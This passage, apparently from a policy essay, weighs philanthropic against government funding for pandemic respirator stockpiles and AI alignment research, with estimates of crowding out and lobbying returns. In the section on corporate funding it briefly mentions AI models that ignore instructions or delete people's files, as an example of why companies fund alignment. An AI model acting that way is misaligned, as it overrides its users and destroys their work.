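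The government also hopes that philanthropists will help fund the lab. If they do, the public money will have created a new demand for philanthropic money. Donors worried about AI are the obvious people to ask, and their gifts are the most likely to reduce funding for alignment research.

### Dividing the work

A common proposal is for philanthropists to pay for early designs and advocacy, and for governments to pay for large purchases. Philanthropists can fund ideas that may fail without needing a vote in Congress. Once a design works, it mainly needs a lot of money, which governments have. Biosecurity funders are partly trying to do this already, since Snyder-Beattie's team wants people to persuade governments to stockpile masks.

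Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an encouraging example of a small early commitment that helped a design reach the point where a government could buy it in bulk. In January 2020, before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an emergency, CEPI agreed to fund the manufacture of the vaccine for its first human trial. By August, the US government had ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. But governments had helped fund CEPI from the beginning, US government scientists had worked on the vaccine, and by August the pandemic was killing about a thousand Americans a day. Persuading a government to buy 30 million masks is much harder when there is no outbreak.

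The American attempt to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA went less well. Nonprofits such as SecureDNA have built tools that check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 the government adopted a rule that federally funded researchers must buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Those researchers are a large part of the market, so suppliers had a strong reason to comply. In 2025 a new administration ordered officials to replace the rule within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. They still had not replaced it in February 2026, when a bill in the Senate was meant to fill the gap. The largest suppliers had kept screening, but smaller ones probably had less reason to.

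The policy barely outlasted the government that adopted it, even though the tools existed and the advocates had won. Respirators are less vulnerable to a change of government. Once the government has bought them, a new administration could neglect the stockpile but would gain little by throwing it away.

A product can also be developed and then not bought, even when the same agency is responsible for both. Two products moved from BioShield to the stockpile in 2025, and up to eleven more are expected to follow by 2029. ASPR warns that its stockpile budget hasn't kept up, and that products with no other buyers could disappear after the government has paid to develop them. A philanthropist who pays for a respirator design and assumes the government will buy the respirators takes the same risk, with less influence over the buyer.

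Timing is another obstacle. Fiscal 2028 is the next budget year that could include a new respirator programme from the start. It begins in October 2027, three months before Snyder-Beattie's deadline for the hardening plan. If Congress is as late as it was for 2026, the money will arrive in February 2028. An emergency bill could be quicker, but Congress usually passes such bills after an emergency has begun.

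Public purchasing could also cost more. The House bill would ban the stockpile from buying from China, so if the cheap overseas masks in the hardening plan are Chinese, the government might have to pay several times as much as a philanthropist, who could still buy them.

As a compromise, philanthropists could buy the first 3 million masks for about $50 million and test how to store, fit and distribute them. This would give officials a tested product and a known price, though 3 million masks wouldn't be enough to keep the country running in the worst pandemic. The government could then buy the other 27 million. If it never did, philanthropists could still buy them later, though they would have lost time.

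### Whether private money replaces public money

Philanthropic spending could also discourage governments from paying, an effect called crowding out. This seems unlikely for biodefence as a whole, because philanthropic budgets are so small. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments in 2025 equalled about 2% of the funding for BARDA, BioShield, the stockpile and pandemic influenza. Congress protected those programmes in 2026 while also rejecting cuts across the health budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that even the House committee's bill gave labour, health and education $16.1 billion more than the President requested.

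Private funding more plausibly displaces government spending when it pays for a specific item. If a foundation had already bought respirators for every critical worker, an official would have trouble justifying a second set. Suppose a foundation spends $500 million on respirators that the government had a 30% chance of buying itself. On average, the foundation adds only $350 million worth of respirators and saves the government the other $150 million. However, the respirators might arrive years earlier, which could matter more than who paid.

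Advocacy has the opposite effect if it works. A $20 million campaign that raises the chance of a $500 million government mask purchase by 10 percentage points would produce $50 million in public spending on average, or $2.50 for every dollar the philanthropist spends. On average, the campaign would fund more masks than buying them directly if it raised the chance by more than 4 points. This assumes that the government's money would otherwise have gone to something with little effect on existential risk. The campaign would do less good if the government paid for the masks by cutting the few stockpile purchases that work against any pathogen.

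Alignment could lose much less money if philanthropists lobbied governments to buy masks instead of buying them themselves. If philanthropists buy $500 million worth of masks and between 17% and 42% of the money would otherwise have gone to alignment, alignment loses between $85 million and $210 million. With a $20 million lobbying campaign, it loses between $3.4 million and $8.4 million at the same percentages. People who object to biosecurity spending because of alignment therefore have a good reason to support the lobbying. But lobbying needs policy experts and well-connected generalists, whom AI safety also wants, so alignment would lose less money but more people.

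### Who else pays for alignment

Governments could pay for alignment too, since preventing an AI takeover is as much a public good as preventing a pandemic. Britain already funds some alignment work. Its extra £120 million (about $160 million) for the AI Security Institute is about as large as Resolution's grant, but also covers testing and technical standards. The institute started The Alignment Project, which OpenAI also supports, so some public money reaches alignment researchers outside the institute.

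Alignment also gets corporate funding, which hardening mostly lacks. An AI company loses customers if its models ignore instructions or delete people's files, so it has a commercial reason to work on at least some kinds of misalignment. It has less reason to work on problems that would appear only in much more powerful systems, or to publish results that help its competitors. No comparable company loses sales because the country has too few respirators. Companies do give to both fields. Stan also reported that Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing power to British AI safety research in the same month that the biosecurity lab got its credits.

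Government money can replace philanthropy more easily in hardening than in alignment, because a purchasing department can check that a respirator meets a standard. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an alignment project will work on a superintelligence, so a funder needs people who can judge research whose value may not be clear for years. Governments can hire such people, as Britain has, but there aren't many of them. This favours asking governments to buy respirators before asking them to fund alignment research, even for someone who considers alignment more important.
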